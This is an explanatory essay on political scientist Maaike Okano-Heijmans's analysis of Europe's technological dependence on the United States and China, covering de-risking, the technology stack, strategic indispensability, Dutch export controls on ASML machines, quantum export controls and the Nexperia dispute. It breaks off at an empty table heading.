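# Maaike Okano-Heijmans on Europe's position between the United States and China in technology and AI

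## Her starting point: Europe as a third actor between Washington and Beijing

Maaike Okano-Heijmans is a political scientist who studies how technology changes relations between states. She leads the programme on the geopolitics of technology and digitalisation at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank on international affairs, which she joined in 2006. According to her Clingendael staff profile, *Maaike Heijmans*, she received her doctorate from the University of Antwerp in 2012 for a thesis on economic diplomacy, with special attention to Japan, where she had studied. In 2019 she was an external expert for an official Dutch advisory report on China. Much of her work is for government. She leads projects for the Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence, wrote a long 2023 report for the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, and until 2020 coordinated a research network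 that advised the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service. She signs her 2026 publications Maaike Heijmans.

Okano-Heijmans argues that the EU and the Netherlands should be able to make their own technology choices despite depending on two larger technological powers, the United States and China. American companies hold nearly 70% of the European market for rented computing infrastructure, and China dominates the supply of critical raw materials for chips and hardware, according to *Europe*, the Danish trade association IT-Branchen's announcement of a talk by her. She wants the EU and the Netherlands to invest in technology that others cannot do without, limit the riskiest dependencies and work with partners in Asia and elsewhere.

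The Dutch foreign minister asked the Advisory Council on International Affairs for advice on Europe's lack of unity towards China, and the council devoted a chapter of *China and the Strategic Tasks for the Netherlands in Europe* (2019) to Europe's position between China and the US. The council argued that Beijing treats trade, technology and security as one subject, and that Washington increasingly does the same. Europe divides them into separate policy areas and so makes itself "invisible as a geostrategic actor". The report is the council's collective text and doesn't show which parts Okano-Heijmans wrote, but her later work starts from the same complaint.

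### The vocabulary

Most of her terms come from EU policy, where politicians use them loosely. Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Kono (2023) tried to define some of them in *Strengthening digital economic security in Europe*. (Alexandre Gomes is a colleague in her programme and a frequent co-author.) Open strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of acting on its own choices while keeping its markets open. EU officials have used the phrase widely since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

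The authors distinguish two kinds of sovereignty. Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to develop and maintain advanced technology without relying on outsiders. Digital sovereignty is its ability to decide on and control digital activities, services and data within its territory, which includes providing critical services and protecting citizens' rights online.

Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors hold that technological sovereignty comes first and makes digital sovereignty possible. For example, a European ministry might run a good tax portal on computers rented in an American cloud provider's data centres. The ministry has a fair amount of digital sovereignty because it decides what the portal does and which data it collects. It has very little technological sovereignty because nobody in the country could build or maintain a replacement for the cloud. On that view, the ministry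 controls its portal only as long as the provider keeps serving the ministry.

Economic security is the protection of an economy against disruption, coercion and unwanted loss of technology. If the ministry keeps a paper procedure ready in case the portal fails, it gains some economic security but no technological sovereignty. The 2023 report recommends analogue back-up plans. Economic coercion is the use of trade, investment or supply to force another state to change a policy. A foreign government would be coercing the country if it threatened to have the portal stopped unless the country dropped a tax on technology companies. A fire in the data centre would also stop the portal, but it would not be coercion.

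The ministry could move its most sensitive records to a European provider and leave the rest where they are. This would be de-risking, which means reducing the dependencies that could do harm while continuing to trade, whereas cancelling every American contract would be decoupling.

Her use of the term "economic security" shifts over time. In a 2023 report, she and her co-authors observed that the European Commission had begun to speak of economic security instead of open strategic autonomy, and they advised the Dutch government to do the same and stop arguing over terminology. The summary of IE University's *Beyond LEGO* (2025), her policy paper on the building blocks of technology, describes economic security as the EU's ability "to make decisions and assert itself in the digital domain". That is close to what the 2023 report calls digital sovereignty. The distinction matters because a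 country can be safe from having a service cut off and still have no say in how it works.

### Three shocks

Why did governments that had long trusted open markets start to worry about who supplies them? Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors name three causes.

The United States and China treat their rivalry with each other as the main one. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and was the world's largest exporter by 2009. In 2018 the first Trump administration began a tariff war, and the quarrel soon spread to technology, first to the Chinese company Huawei's equipment in 5G mobile networks and then to China's ability to make advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China and pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to add their own restrictions. Both announced them within months.

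The pandemic showed how much governments and companies had come to depend on online platforms and cloud services, which kept them working through the lockdowns. It also showed European leaders the danger of relying on one source, because China's strict lockdowns cut its factory output so much that supply chains elsewhere broke.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the third shock. Europe depended on an unreliable partner for energy, so its governments had few options for responding. The Ukrainian state kept functioning under bombardment, partly because it had moved data and services to the cloud and partly because Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, kept remote regions connected.

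These cases provide different kinds of evidence for economic security. Chinese factories closed because of a virus and a health policy, not to force anything on Europe. The closures are a good argument for having a second supplier but little evidence about coercion. The energy crisis bears more directly on coercion because the supplier was also the aggressor. In 2023 the authors could present digital services, many of them American, as a source of help in both the pandemic and the war without much unease.

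### Why de-risk, and at what price

Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors prefer de-risking to decoupling, calling it "more moderate and realistic" given how much the European and Chinese economies depend on each other. They trace the idea of decoupling to the United States during the pandemic. The United States had also moved towards de-risking by May 2023, when President Biden said at the G7 summit that his government wanted to de-risk and diversify. The summit's communiqué used the same term. A company might de-risk through a "China plus one" plan, keeping its Chinese supplier and adding one in, say, India or Vietnam.

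The authors acknowledge that a second supplier usually costs more than relying on one cheap one. They write that Europe has to find the point where autonomy and market openness meet, and that this "may not always be the most economically optimal solution". They accept the loss in return for a lower risk of coercion, provided the state does not intervene too much in the economy. But they give no figure, so a finance minister who accepts their argument would still not know how much to spend on reducing that risk.

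De-risking also raises the question of how open the economy will remain. The Clingendael Institute's *Open strategic autonomy* (January 2023) described Europe as turning towards "a geostrategic, more closed economy thinking". Each new exception to free trade may be reasonable by itself, but enough of them together would leave an economy that is no longer very open.

### The United States, from partner to dependency

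In 2020 Okano-Heijmans's worry was China, and she treated the United States mainly as an ally with its own interests. In *Navigating the US-China Trade-Tech Stand-Off*, written about Japan before that year's US presidential election, she expected the result to bring cosmetic changes at most and to leave America's confrontational approach to China in place. She noted that Tokyo, more than EU governments, acted on the understanding that it had to cooperate with Washington.

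That December she and Brigitte Dekker edited the Clingendael Institute's *Dealing with China on high-tech issues* (2020), a collection of eight contributions from six countries. They asked every contributor how the US and the EU, with partners in Asia, could address "the shared challenge of a stronger and more assertive China". This framed the US as Europe's partner from the start, and the three contributions from American think tanks probably reinforced that framing. The editors did find obstacles to cooperation, namely protectionism, real or perceived, and disagreement over how to weigh business interests, individuals' interests and state security in governing technology. She also opened a Clingendael webinar in the same series, *#2 European strategic autonomy on high-tech*. The organisers asked whether European autonomy was a protectionist turn or could also be good for transatlantic cooperation,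 so they were still judging autonomy by its effect on the alliance.

In 2023, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues still treat the United States mainly as a partner. They list it with India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as countries that share Europe's interests, and recommend working with them in small groups on subjects such as chips. But they also write that dependence on foreign technology, such as American cloud services, complicates European sovereignty, and they call Washington's economic and foreign policy "increasingly combative". When they discuss fears of economic coercion, the state they name is China.

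Her later publications take a cooler tone. In a brief on cloud sovereignty, Okano-Heijmans argues that such sovereignty requires trust, security and diversification as well as good technology, and that current American offers do not necessarily ensure the first three. The 2025 paper for IE University in Madrid describes Europe's over-dependence on "third countries" and considers its position towards the United States and China together.

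Her plainest statement is from March 2026. In *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World*, Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes (2026) describe Chinese rules that require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". They then write that American foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications, "pose a similar challenge for countries that use them". As evidence, they cite a July 2025 executive order that seeks to keep what the Trump administration calls "woke" AI out of the federal government, and American health aid that comes with long-term data-sharing agreements.

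The comparison is loose, because the Chinese rules cover generated content in general, while the American order covers only what the federal government uses. The order affects users outside the United States only if companies change the models they sell everywhere to satisfy one large customer. The health aid is better evidence that Washington uses other countries' needs as leverage, though it has nothing to do with AI models.

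Other writers offer stronger evidence. *Get over your X*, a European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) plan for escaping American technology, lists several cases. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after US sanctions. The Trump administration used tariffs to press the EU to weaken its digital rules. American officials also threatened to shut off Starlink in Ukraine unless Kyiv agreed to a minerals deal. The 2023 report had presented Starlink in Ukraine as a success, but the threat shows the risk of depending on it. Pollet (2026) reported in *How Trump Supercharged the EU’s Tech Independence Push* that by June 2026 such actions and the threats towards Greenland had won over the EU's free-market holdouts, who had resisted French calls to favour European technology companies.

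ECFR adds that the problem predates Trump, since Biden limited how many American AI chips some EU member states could import in his last weeks in office. This fits what Okano-Heijmans wrote in 2020, when she doubted that an American election would change much, although she was writing about policy towards China.

Okano-Heijmans had already described Europe's dependence on American technology in 2023. By 2025, events had given her good reason to revise her view of how likely an American government was to exploit it. Her central idea needed no revision, because she and her co-authors had explained sovereignty as the freedom to choose between trading partners and solutions, which applies as readily to an American cloud as to a Chinese 5G network.

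She does not treat the two powers as equal risks, however. The 2026 brief puts over-reliance on American AI alongside over-reliance on Chinese AI, but it distinguishes a market-driven American model of governance from a state-directed, ideological Chinese one, and it connects Chinese data collection with surveillance and influence operations. In 2023 she and her co-authors wrote that the EU wants to be a geopolitical actor "next to" the United States and China, which does not have to mean equally distant from both.

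### The defence objection

Critics of European technological independence point out that the United States also defends Europe, and China does not. Chmura (2026), in *European Tech Sovereignty and the Security Risks of Decoupling*, reports warnings from security planners that European militaries and critical services rely on American software, cloud and data tools, so rapid decoupling could open short-term gaps in their capabilities. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* makes a related case for staying close, presenting the United States as a country that knows it needs allies in technology. It quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who says that complete self-containment is unrealistic for any country and that "America wants to help". Kratsios is probably right about self-containment, but his offer of help comes from the administration whose conduct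 raised doubts about relying on the United States.

Okano-Heijmans's work answers the defence objection only indirectly. She argues for de-risking, while Chmura warns about rapid decoupling and expects selective diversification to deepen, which is roughly what Okano-Heijmans recommends. But her answer is insufficient where civilian and military systems overlap. A ministry can move its tax records to a European provider without weakening any army, but an army that replaces the software it uses to share data with American forces might well weaken itself, at least for some years. Deciding between such cases requires a judgment about military need, which a general preference for the less risky supplier does not provide, because in defence keeping a supplier and replacing it are both risky.

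Military reliance can also be a reason to hurry. After the Trump administration cut off intelligence-sharing and weapons deliveries to Ukraine, Europeans began to fear similar treatment, according to *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. A government that can withhold both protection and software has more leverage than one that can withhold only software. The Clingendael Institute, where Okano-Heijmans works, has since applied the language of autonomy to defence in *Europe’s Path to Strategic Autonomy in the Defence Industry* (2026), a report she did not write. Its aim is a Europe that can defend itself without "excessive reliance" on outsiders, above all the United States.

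## Which technologies Europe should control itself

A government that wants fewer risky dependencies has to decide which to tackle first, because it cannot afford to replace every foreign supplier. Okano-Heijmans approaches that decision through the technology stack, the layers from raw materials to applications that make a digital service work. Software engineers had long used the term for the parts of a single product, but in a January 2023 report for the Clingendael Institute, she applied it to Europe's position as a whole. She described digital sovereignty in the report as "having a choice at each layer of the Stack".

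Her stack has eleven layers. The bottom two are the planet and its raw materials. Hard infrastructure (chips, batteries, cables, antennas) comes next, followed by soft infrastructure, such as operating systems and databases, which customers increasingly rent as cloud services. The next four are data, intelligence, applications and services, and user interfaces. The top three, called smart habitat, neo-collectives and neo-governance, concern digital society and culture more than equipment.

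When Okano-Heijmans and colleagues compared six countries later that year, they kept only five layers: raw materials, hard infrastructure, soft infrastructure, data, and applications and services. They left out the intelligence layer, where AI models would naturally fit, because it seemed "relatively insignificant" for autonomy. By 2025, however, she and her co-authors listed algorithms alongside data among the essential building blocks.

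### An AI chatbot, layer by layer

Okano-Heijmans wrote *Beyond LEGO*, the April 2025 paper for IE University, with Jelle van den Wijngaard and Alexandre Ferreira Gomes, who also worked on the 2023 report. The paper uses an AI chatbot to show how the layers fit together. Suppose a Dutch hospital runs such a chatbot to answer patients' questions.

The chatbot needs chips, and making the hardware requires rare earth elements. China refines about 90% of these, according to the publisher's account of IE University's paper *Reducing Europe’s Technological Dependencies Through Strategic Indispensability*. If China stopped exporting them, patients would notice nothing at first, because the servers already exist. Later, new machines would become more expensive and take longer to arrive. The shortage could last for years, since refineries elsewhere take a long time to build.

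Making AI chips depends on companies in several countries. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power*, a companion article by Ferreira Gomes and van den Wijngaard (2025), puts the American designer Nvidia's share of its market at up to 84% and estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. Europe's strength is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If chip deliveries stopped, the hospital's chatbot would keep working, but the hospital could not expand it or easily replace broken hardware.

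It probably rents those servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If the provider closed the account, the chatbot would go offline unless the hospital kept a working copy elsewhere. Even if service continues, American law can give the US government access to data that American companies hold. The Center for the Governance of Change's *Securing Europe's Digital Future* (2025), a brief based on *Beyond LEGO*, suggests that the risk of misuse may be low in normal conditions but is serious in a geopolitical crisis. It also indicates how common the hospital's position is, citing a figure from the EuroStack report (discussed below) that more than 80% of the digital infrastructure and services Europeans use are imported.

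The chatbot's answers come from a foundation model, which SUERF's *Unpacking the AI supply chain* treats as a separate layer between training data and applications. If the hospital uses a closed model over the internet, the developer can withdraw it. If it downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, nobody else can switch that copy off, though improvements may stop coming. Choosing an open model is also a political decision. *To Save Europe’s AI Future, Choose Openness Over Protectionism*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, cites research that puts Chinese models at 17.1% of global downloads and American ones at 15.8%.

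The chat window that patients see is the easiest part to replace. Europe's dependence here mostly means lost money and opportunity, because American companies hold so much of the consumer market that local ones struggle to grow.

A failure near the top of the stack does damage immediately, while one near the bottom takes months to do damage and may take years to repair. Stockpiles and additional mines help with raw materials, but they don't help a hospital that has just lost its cloud account. In 2023, Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors asked for back-up plans in every layer and observed that governments had started on them only for raw materials. They also proposed separating the more sensitive parts of a system from the rest, as some countries do when they allow Huawei equipment at the edge of their mobile networks but not in the core.

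### Promote, shape, regulate, protect

The stack shows where a dependence lies, and the 2023 report sorts what governments can do about it into four kinds of policy. "Promote" policies build up Europe's economy through trade, investment and innovation, for instance by funding a European cloud company. "Protect" policies reduce vulnerabilities, for instance by screening a foreign bid for that company. "Regulate" policies supply the legal basis for protection, and "shape" policies use diplomacy and rules to influence what other countries do.

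Okano-Heijmans and colleagues concluded that Europe had done much more regulating and protecting than promoting and shaping. The EU had quickly adopted investment screening, export controls and an instrument against economic coercion, while concrete steps to build up its own technology lagged. This conclusion rests on their judgment of which policies had produced results, not on a count of measures. A count would depend heavily on how one classifies each law, since their overview of EU measures puts the Artificial Intelligence Act and the Critical Raw Materials Act in both groups.

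Their reasons for worrying about the imbalance are more persuasive. Protection makes promotion harder, because a start-up barred from selling shares to certain foreign investors must find the money elsewhere. They therefore gently criticised the Netherlands for staying out of the European Tech Champions Initiative, a fund meant to keep promising companies in Europe. They said such funds might be a "necessary short-term evil", but thought the lasting solution was to reform visas, labour systems, banking and education.

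Technical standards illustrate what "shape" means. A standard is an agreed specification that lets equipment from different makers work together, and a company whose technology becomes the standard starts with an advantage over its competitors. In *Standardisation with Chinese characteristics*, a 2025 report, Ferreira Gomes and Okano-Heijmans argue that China has moved since 2018 from adopting standards to setting them. Beijing coordinates its large companies, state bodies and diplomats behind a single plan, and uses its infrastructure projects abroad to spread the resulting standards. Europe has taken part in international standard-setting since the founding of the International Telecommunication Union in 1865. The EU adopted a standardisation strategy in 2022, but according to the report it still lacks money, coordination and key steps for putting the strategy into practice.

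Chinese standards spread abroad with the equipment that China sells. The EU can write rules for products it does not make, but if Europe sells less equipment, it will probably have less say over how equipment works.

### The argument for strategic indispensability

*Beyond LEGO* is more specific about where promotion money should go. It recommends strategic indispensability, which means holding chokepoints that others need, so that cutting you off also hurts them. (A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace.)

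The argument rests on the claim that Europe cannot lead in every layer of technology, which chips alone make plausible. Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* reports a forecast from the European Commission's own research that the EU will reach 11.7% of world chip production by 2030, against a target of 20%. ASML estimates that reaching the target would cost more than €250 billion, and Europe would still depend on other countries for other steps in the process. Even the United States cannot meet its own chip needs, despite spending enormous sums on domestic factories.

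A region that cannot make every technology itself can still make some that others cannot do without. The usual example is ASML, whose machines chipmakers use to produce roughly 90% of the world's semiconductors, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025) from EUISS, the EU's security think tank. Foreign governments whose economies need those chips therefore have more to lose from coercing Europe. Teer, de Ruijter and Rademaker, of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, compare this to a "geopolitical insurance policy" in which a state pays in advance for a more central place in the supply chain. They say only that such a position "may help" to dissuade rivals. The Clingendael Institute's summary of *Beyond LEGO* is similarly careful and refers to reducing the risk of coercion.

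Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors conclude from this that funding should go to areas where the EU already competes, especially those where it can control a chokepoint. This is the weakest step in their argument. ASML was far from dominant when it received state support in the 1980s, according to the 2023 report, so a rule of backing existing strengths would have excluded it. The Center for the Governance of Change's brief widens the rule to technologies with "high growth potential", which would make a young ASML eligible, but also a great many companies that will never become important.

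A commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute goes further and warns against spending everything on "yesterday's frontier". It recommends disciplined bets on fields where nobody has yet locked in the technology, such as quantum computing, fusion energy and AI for science. Both approaches include quantum technology, where the Dutch government already invests heavily, but they differ on how much money a government should be prepared to lose on failed investments.

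### Leverage and choice

Indispensability fits Okano-Heijmans's earlier demand for a choice at each layer if "choice" means having more than one acceptable supplier, since nobody then has to build a complete European stack. But a chokepoint gives Europe leverage without adding suppliers. If a hospital has only one possible cloud provider, Europe's leverage through ASML may make that provider less likely to cut it off, but the hospital still cannot bargain over price or move its data somewhere safer.

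Strength in one layer can secure access to another if the two are closely connected. TSMC needs ASML's machines and Europe needs TSMC's chips, so each side can hurt the other directly. Daan Pisa, a researcher quoted in TNO Vector's *From containers to the cloud* (2025), considers this kind of "robust and reciprocal" dependence safe.

The connection is much looser for the cloud. If Washington ordered an American provider to cut off a European ministry, European governments could threaten to stop ASML's deliveries. That threat might deter a cut-off, but it would do little to end one quickly. The ministry would go offline that day, while American companies would feel the effect only once new chips grew scarce, because chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea would keep using the machines they have. European data centres would run short of the same chips. ASML is not fully independent either.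 IAI's *Beyond the European Chips Act* (2026) points out that American dominance in chip-related intellectual property affects it too.

Besides chokepoints, *Beyond LEGO* recommends more varied sources of raw materials and support for European cloud providers such as OVHcloud and STACKIT, according to IE University. Procurement rules would favour these providers in health care and public administration. Yet the Center for the Governance of Change puts European companies' share of the market for rented computing infrastructure at barely 10%, so the cloud is hardly an existing European strength. The better reason to fund these providers is that ministries and hospitals need a European service they can switch to. Funding existing strengths is a sensible way to gain leverage, but a poor way to decide which services need a European alternative.

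Investment may connect the layers better than threats do. Bits&Chips' *The European AI stack* reports that in September 2025 ASML led a $2 billion funding round for the French AI developer Mistral and agreed to use its models. The deal gave Europe's main model developer capital and a large industrial customer.

### How much of the stack to build

EuroStack is the most ambitious alternative. The EuroStack report, published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), treats the layers as one system whose parts must work together. Two of its co-authors, writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS (2025), criticise the EU for having separate policies for chips, supercomputing and cloud services, and call for a "sovereign, independent European technology stack".

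They are right that the layers depend on one another. A European cloud company that fills its data centres with Nvidia chips still depends on a foreign supplier, only one layer down. But if partial measures only shift dependence from one layer to another, Europe has to pay for nearly everything before it is safe, and the chip figures show how expensive a single layer can be. *Beyond LEGO* cites EuroStack's diagnosis as a landmark, but its own advice to concentrate funding suggests a smaller programme.

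ECFR's plan uses the EuroStack name but is less ambitious. It would build "just enough" European capacity in space, chips, cloud computing and AI first, because ECFR considers the danger of foreign pressure greatest there. This is close to what the hospital needs, since a European cloud can run its essential services in an emergency without matching every feature of Amazon's. But a government has to decide how much is enough. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* offers some help by assessing how hard a component would be to replace and how much damage its loss would do. On those criteria, a European back-up for the hospital's patient records is a much higher priority than one for its newsletter.

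The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to secure access to foreign chips by making itself indispensable, instead of trying to rebuild the industry at home. The CEPA paper also supports using strengths such as ASML, but it proposes the cheaper step of requiring publicly funded AI computing centres to use open software between chips and applications. Researchers could then change chip suppliers without rewriting years of work. Europe would not need to create its own chipmaker for this, but it would only work where another supplier sells comparable chips.

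Of these, "just enough" capacity best complements Okano-Heijmans's argument, because it covers the services that leverage does little to protect. Indispensability remains the better strategy for advanced chips, because even a very large European programme would leave the EU dependent on others.

### The Commission's 2026 package

In 2026 the European Commission presented a package on technology sovereignty. In its communication, the Commission argues that a stronger technological base creates "strategic counterweights" and so allows Europe to remain open to the world. This reasoning resembles Okano-Heijmans's. The proposals include a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act, a plan for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector, and an open-source strategy. They partly address the shortage of "promote" policies that she and her co-authors described in 2023.

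International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, criticises the package for a different reason. It finds that nearly all the proposals pursue autonomy and industrial capacity, while the Commission has said much less about how Europeans should govern critical digital systems. The 2023 report argued that any policy should start with a similar question: what kind of digital society do we want? A European provider can misuse patients' data too, and an industrial programme does nothing to prevent that.

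Spending figures support the claim that Europe cannot lead everywhere. In 2025 the Commission set out to raise €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital investment that year. The comparison is rough, since the companies build worldwide and not only for AI, but the EU will not match their scale. The gigafactories could still be worth building if they give hospitals, universities and companies somewhere to run models when an American provider is unavailable. They will probably still need American-designed chips.

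A lack of money is also only part of the problem. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, attributes Europe's lag partly to a fragmented market, the lack of a single capital market and relatively high energy costs. A new computing centre fixes none of these, and high energy prices make it more expensive to run.

Europeans can also lose access to a foreign model for reasons that have nothing to do with Europe. If Washington used export controls to make an American developer withdraw its best models for a few weeks, European customers would have to do without them, even though their governments had no part in the dispute.

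Such a case would show a weakness in the theory of indispensability. A chokepoint can discourage a government from putting pressure on Europe, but it offers much less protection against a decision made for domestic or security reasons that happens to affect European customers. Like the fire in the data centre, the order would stop their service without anyone meaning to coerce them. A hospital whose chatbot used one of the withdrawn models would need a different model, already tested and ready to run.

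## Export controls and the risk of economic coercion

A government gains leverage from a chokepoint only if it can decide who gets the product. Export controls provide that power by requiring a licence before certain goods or knowledge may leave the country. The Netherlands has used them on ASML's machines since 2019, at first under American pressure and now partly to resist that pressure.

### ASML's machines and the Dutch licence

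A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, so more transistors fit on a chip. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the shortest wavelength in the industry. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines have Japanese competitors. TSMC needs EUV to make the best AI chips in large numbers. A factory without EUV can partly compensate by exposing each wafer several times on a good DUV machine, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

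EU law provides a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each member state decides on export licences itself because national security remains a national responsibility. ASML therefore applies to the Dutch government, and the European Commission cannot overrule its decision.

In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML export EUV machines to China. After Washington imposed its own chip restrictions in October 2022, it pressed the Dutch to restrict DUV machines as well. The Dutch government announced new controls on EUV and the more advanced DUV machines in March 2023, and they took effect that September. The rules name no country, though they mainly affect China.

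The government gave parliament three aims for the controls: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to prevent unwanted long-term dependencies, and to preserve the country's technological lead. The last aim is economic, which makes it harder to tell allies and customers that the controls are only about security.

### The case for acting through the EU

In August 2019, before most of this happened, Okano-Heijmans and Brigitte Dekker published a Clingendael report whose title refers to "the need for EU action on export control". At the time the Dutch government hesitated to give the Commission even a coordinating role. It changed its mind slowly, and more clearly from the end of 2022, when it realised that ASML's position also exposed the Netherlands to foreign pressure.

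In their 2023 report, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues relayed criticism that the Dutch government had acted too readily on export controls for chip equipment, with little consultation of the EU and other member states. They expected this to make other governments less willing to follow, and advised: "Do not run alone".

They also warned that the Netherlands had "already exposed itself" to Chinese coercion through the controls, and said a review of its critical supply chains was imperative. They cited the precedent of Lithuania, which in 2021 let Taiwan open a representative office under the name "Taiwanese". China responded by blocking Lithuanian goods at customs. It also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian suppliers, which hurt more because Lithuania sold little to China directly.

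China's treatment of Lithuania is a good precedent for how it might coerce the Netherlands, but a weaker one for whether it would. China could do without Lithuanian products, whereas its chipmakers want ASML's machines. If that kind of dependence deters coercion, Beijing should have been more careful with the Dutch than with the Lithuanians.

### The quantum study

*Balancing openness, economic security and national security* (Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Dekker, April 2024) uses quantum technology as a case study to examine what Europe should do differently next time. Quantum technology uses the behaviour of very small particles to compute, communicate or measure. Governments worry that a large quantum computer could break today's encryption. Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors did the research for Quantum Delta NL, the organisation behind the Dutch quantum industry, which has an interest in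 keeping its markets open.

They interviewed experts and held two scenario workshops in November and December 2023. The workshops assumed competition with China and varied how closely EU states cooperate on export controls and how far the United States works with them, which produced four scenarios for 2030. They judged a coordinated EU with a cooperative United States the most desirable, but admitted that many would find it utopian. More plausibly, they hoped for somewhat more cooperation, both within the EU and with the United States, than in 2024.

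China's behaviour later mattered a great deal, but the workshop design treated it as fixed. Participants therefore could not compare a future in which Beijing retaliates with one in which it does not.

Much of the study concerns timing. The chip industry has known suppliers and chokepoints, while quantum companies are still working out which designs will succeed. Controls that come too early can scare off investors and research partners, and they make it harder to see what rivals are doing. MERICS (2024), a German research institute on China, likewise considers controls harder to design in a field without clear frontrunners. According to *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing* (2025), the Netherlands is one of several countries that already restrict quantum computers with specifications nobody can yet build, such as 2,000 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer).

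The main recommendation is for member states that have a given technology to form a coalition, agree on controls among themselves, and then bring those controls to the rest of the EU. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods already provides a legal route. A state can notify the others of a national control, and those states can then require licences for the same goods. The Netherlands had begun to use this route for chip equipment and Spain for quantum technology. A coalition would be faster than waiting for 27 governments, and its members would share any retaliation.

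The authors also want Europe to hire more people who understand export controls, because the US Commerce Department has a large specialised staff and European governments do not. They propose sharing information and assessing risks jointly with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. They advise Europe to "identify and own choke points" in quantum supply chains so that it becomes indispensable.

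Their case for quantum chokepoints is in tension with their account of ASML, in which owning a chokepoint made the Netherlands vulnerable to pressure from both Washington and Beijing. They answer that a coordinated EU would shield the owner. The case therefore depends on whether European governments are willing to defend one another's companies.

### Do the controls work?

One objection to export controls is that they lead China to do without Western suppliers. Wired-Gov's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* (2025) makes this case for quantum technology and shows technicians in Hefei assembling a dilution refrigerator, which cools a quantum computer to near absolute zero. A year later, The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) reported that an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies still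 listed dilution refrigerators among the best targets for coordinated controls, because few companies make them and those companies are in allied countries. Both views can be right for a while, since a control can delay a rival by some years and also give it a reason to build a replacement. The control's value depends on what Europe does with those years, and Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors therefore ask for investment alongside controls.

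Lost sales are a more immediate objection to the controls. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Yet the company reported record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter and a profit of €5 billion, mostly thanks to demand for AI, so the controls have clearly not crippled it. But the AI boom hides losses that would hurt in an ordinary year, and a quantum start-up with a handful of customers has no comparable source of income to offset them. The study's call to consult companies and to treat quantum computing, communication and sensing separately is most persuasive for such start-ups.

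Critics also object that the Dutch are carrying out American policy. The history of the ASML controls supports this objection, since Washington asked first each time. Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors largely agree, and warn that Europe could end up "jumping on the bandwagon". They don't conclude that the controls were wrong, because they think Europe shares many of America's concerns about China. But they want Europe to decide for itself which goods are dangerous, before Washington asks.

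They add that member states will resist Washington more easily once they depend on it less for defence, and that this dependence makes eastern and Nordic governments especially accommodating. That is realistic, but it means that staffing and consultation can have only a limited effect until Europe can defend itself.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as the transistors and diodes that cars use in large numbers. It is based in Nijmegen and was once a division of the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Chinese investors bought it in 2017 for an estimated €2.75 billion, years before the Netherlands had a general law for screening such deals. The Chinese company Wingtech later took it over.

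The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. In late September 2025 it extended the restrictions to Nexperia and other companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had resisted changes that would have let the company count as fully Dutch and avoid the restrictions, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*.

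A day later, on 30 September, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had applied before. The government's announcement, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), cites serious governance shortcomings and the risk that Nexperia's products would become unavailable in an emergency. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025), Karremans told MPs that crucial knowledge might otherwise leak to China, and most accepted this but thought he might have handled the matter differently. On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Zhang as a director.

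China had already retaliated in early October, when its commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. About 70% of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that assembles and tests chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. European carmakers soon warned that they might have to stop production.

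Karremans suspended his seven-week-old order on 19 November after what he called constructive meetings with the Chinese authorities. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he described China's steps to restore the supply of chips as "a show of goodwill". Pressure from China's export ban was probably not his only reason, because Washington had suspended its new ownership rule that month as part of a truce with Beijing.

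Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia after the suspension, because the court's measures stayed in force. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026), the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons in February 2026 to doubt Nexperia's earlier management, and also cited some of Wingtech's actions since October. Meanwhile, the Chinese subsidiary looked for other wafer suppliers and itself began making small batches of some products on larger wafers. In July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Beijing to try to end the dispute but failed. By September the subsidiary had largely rebuilt its supply chain inside China.

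The parties then took their quarrel to the courts:

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
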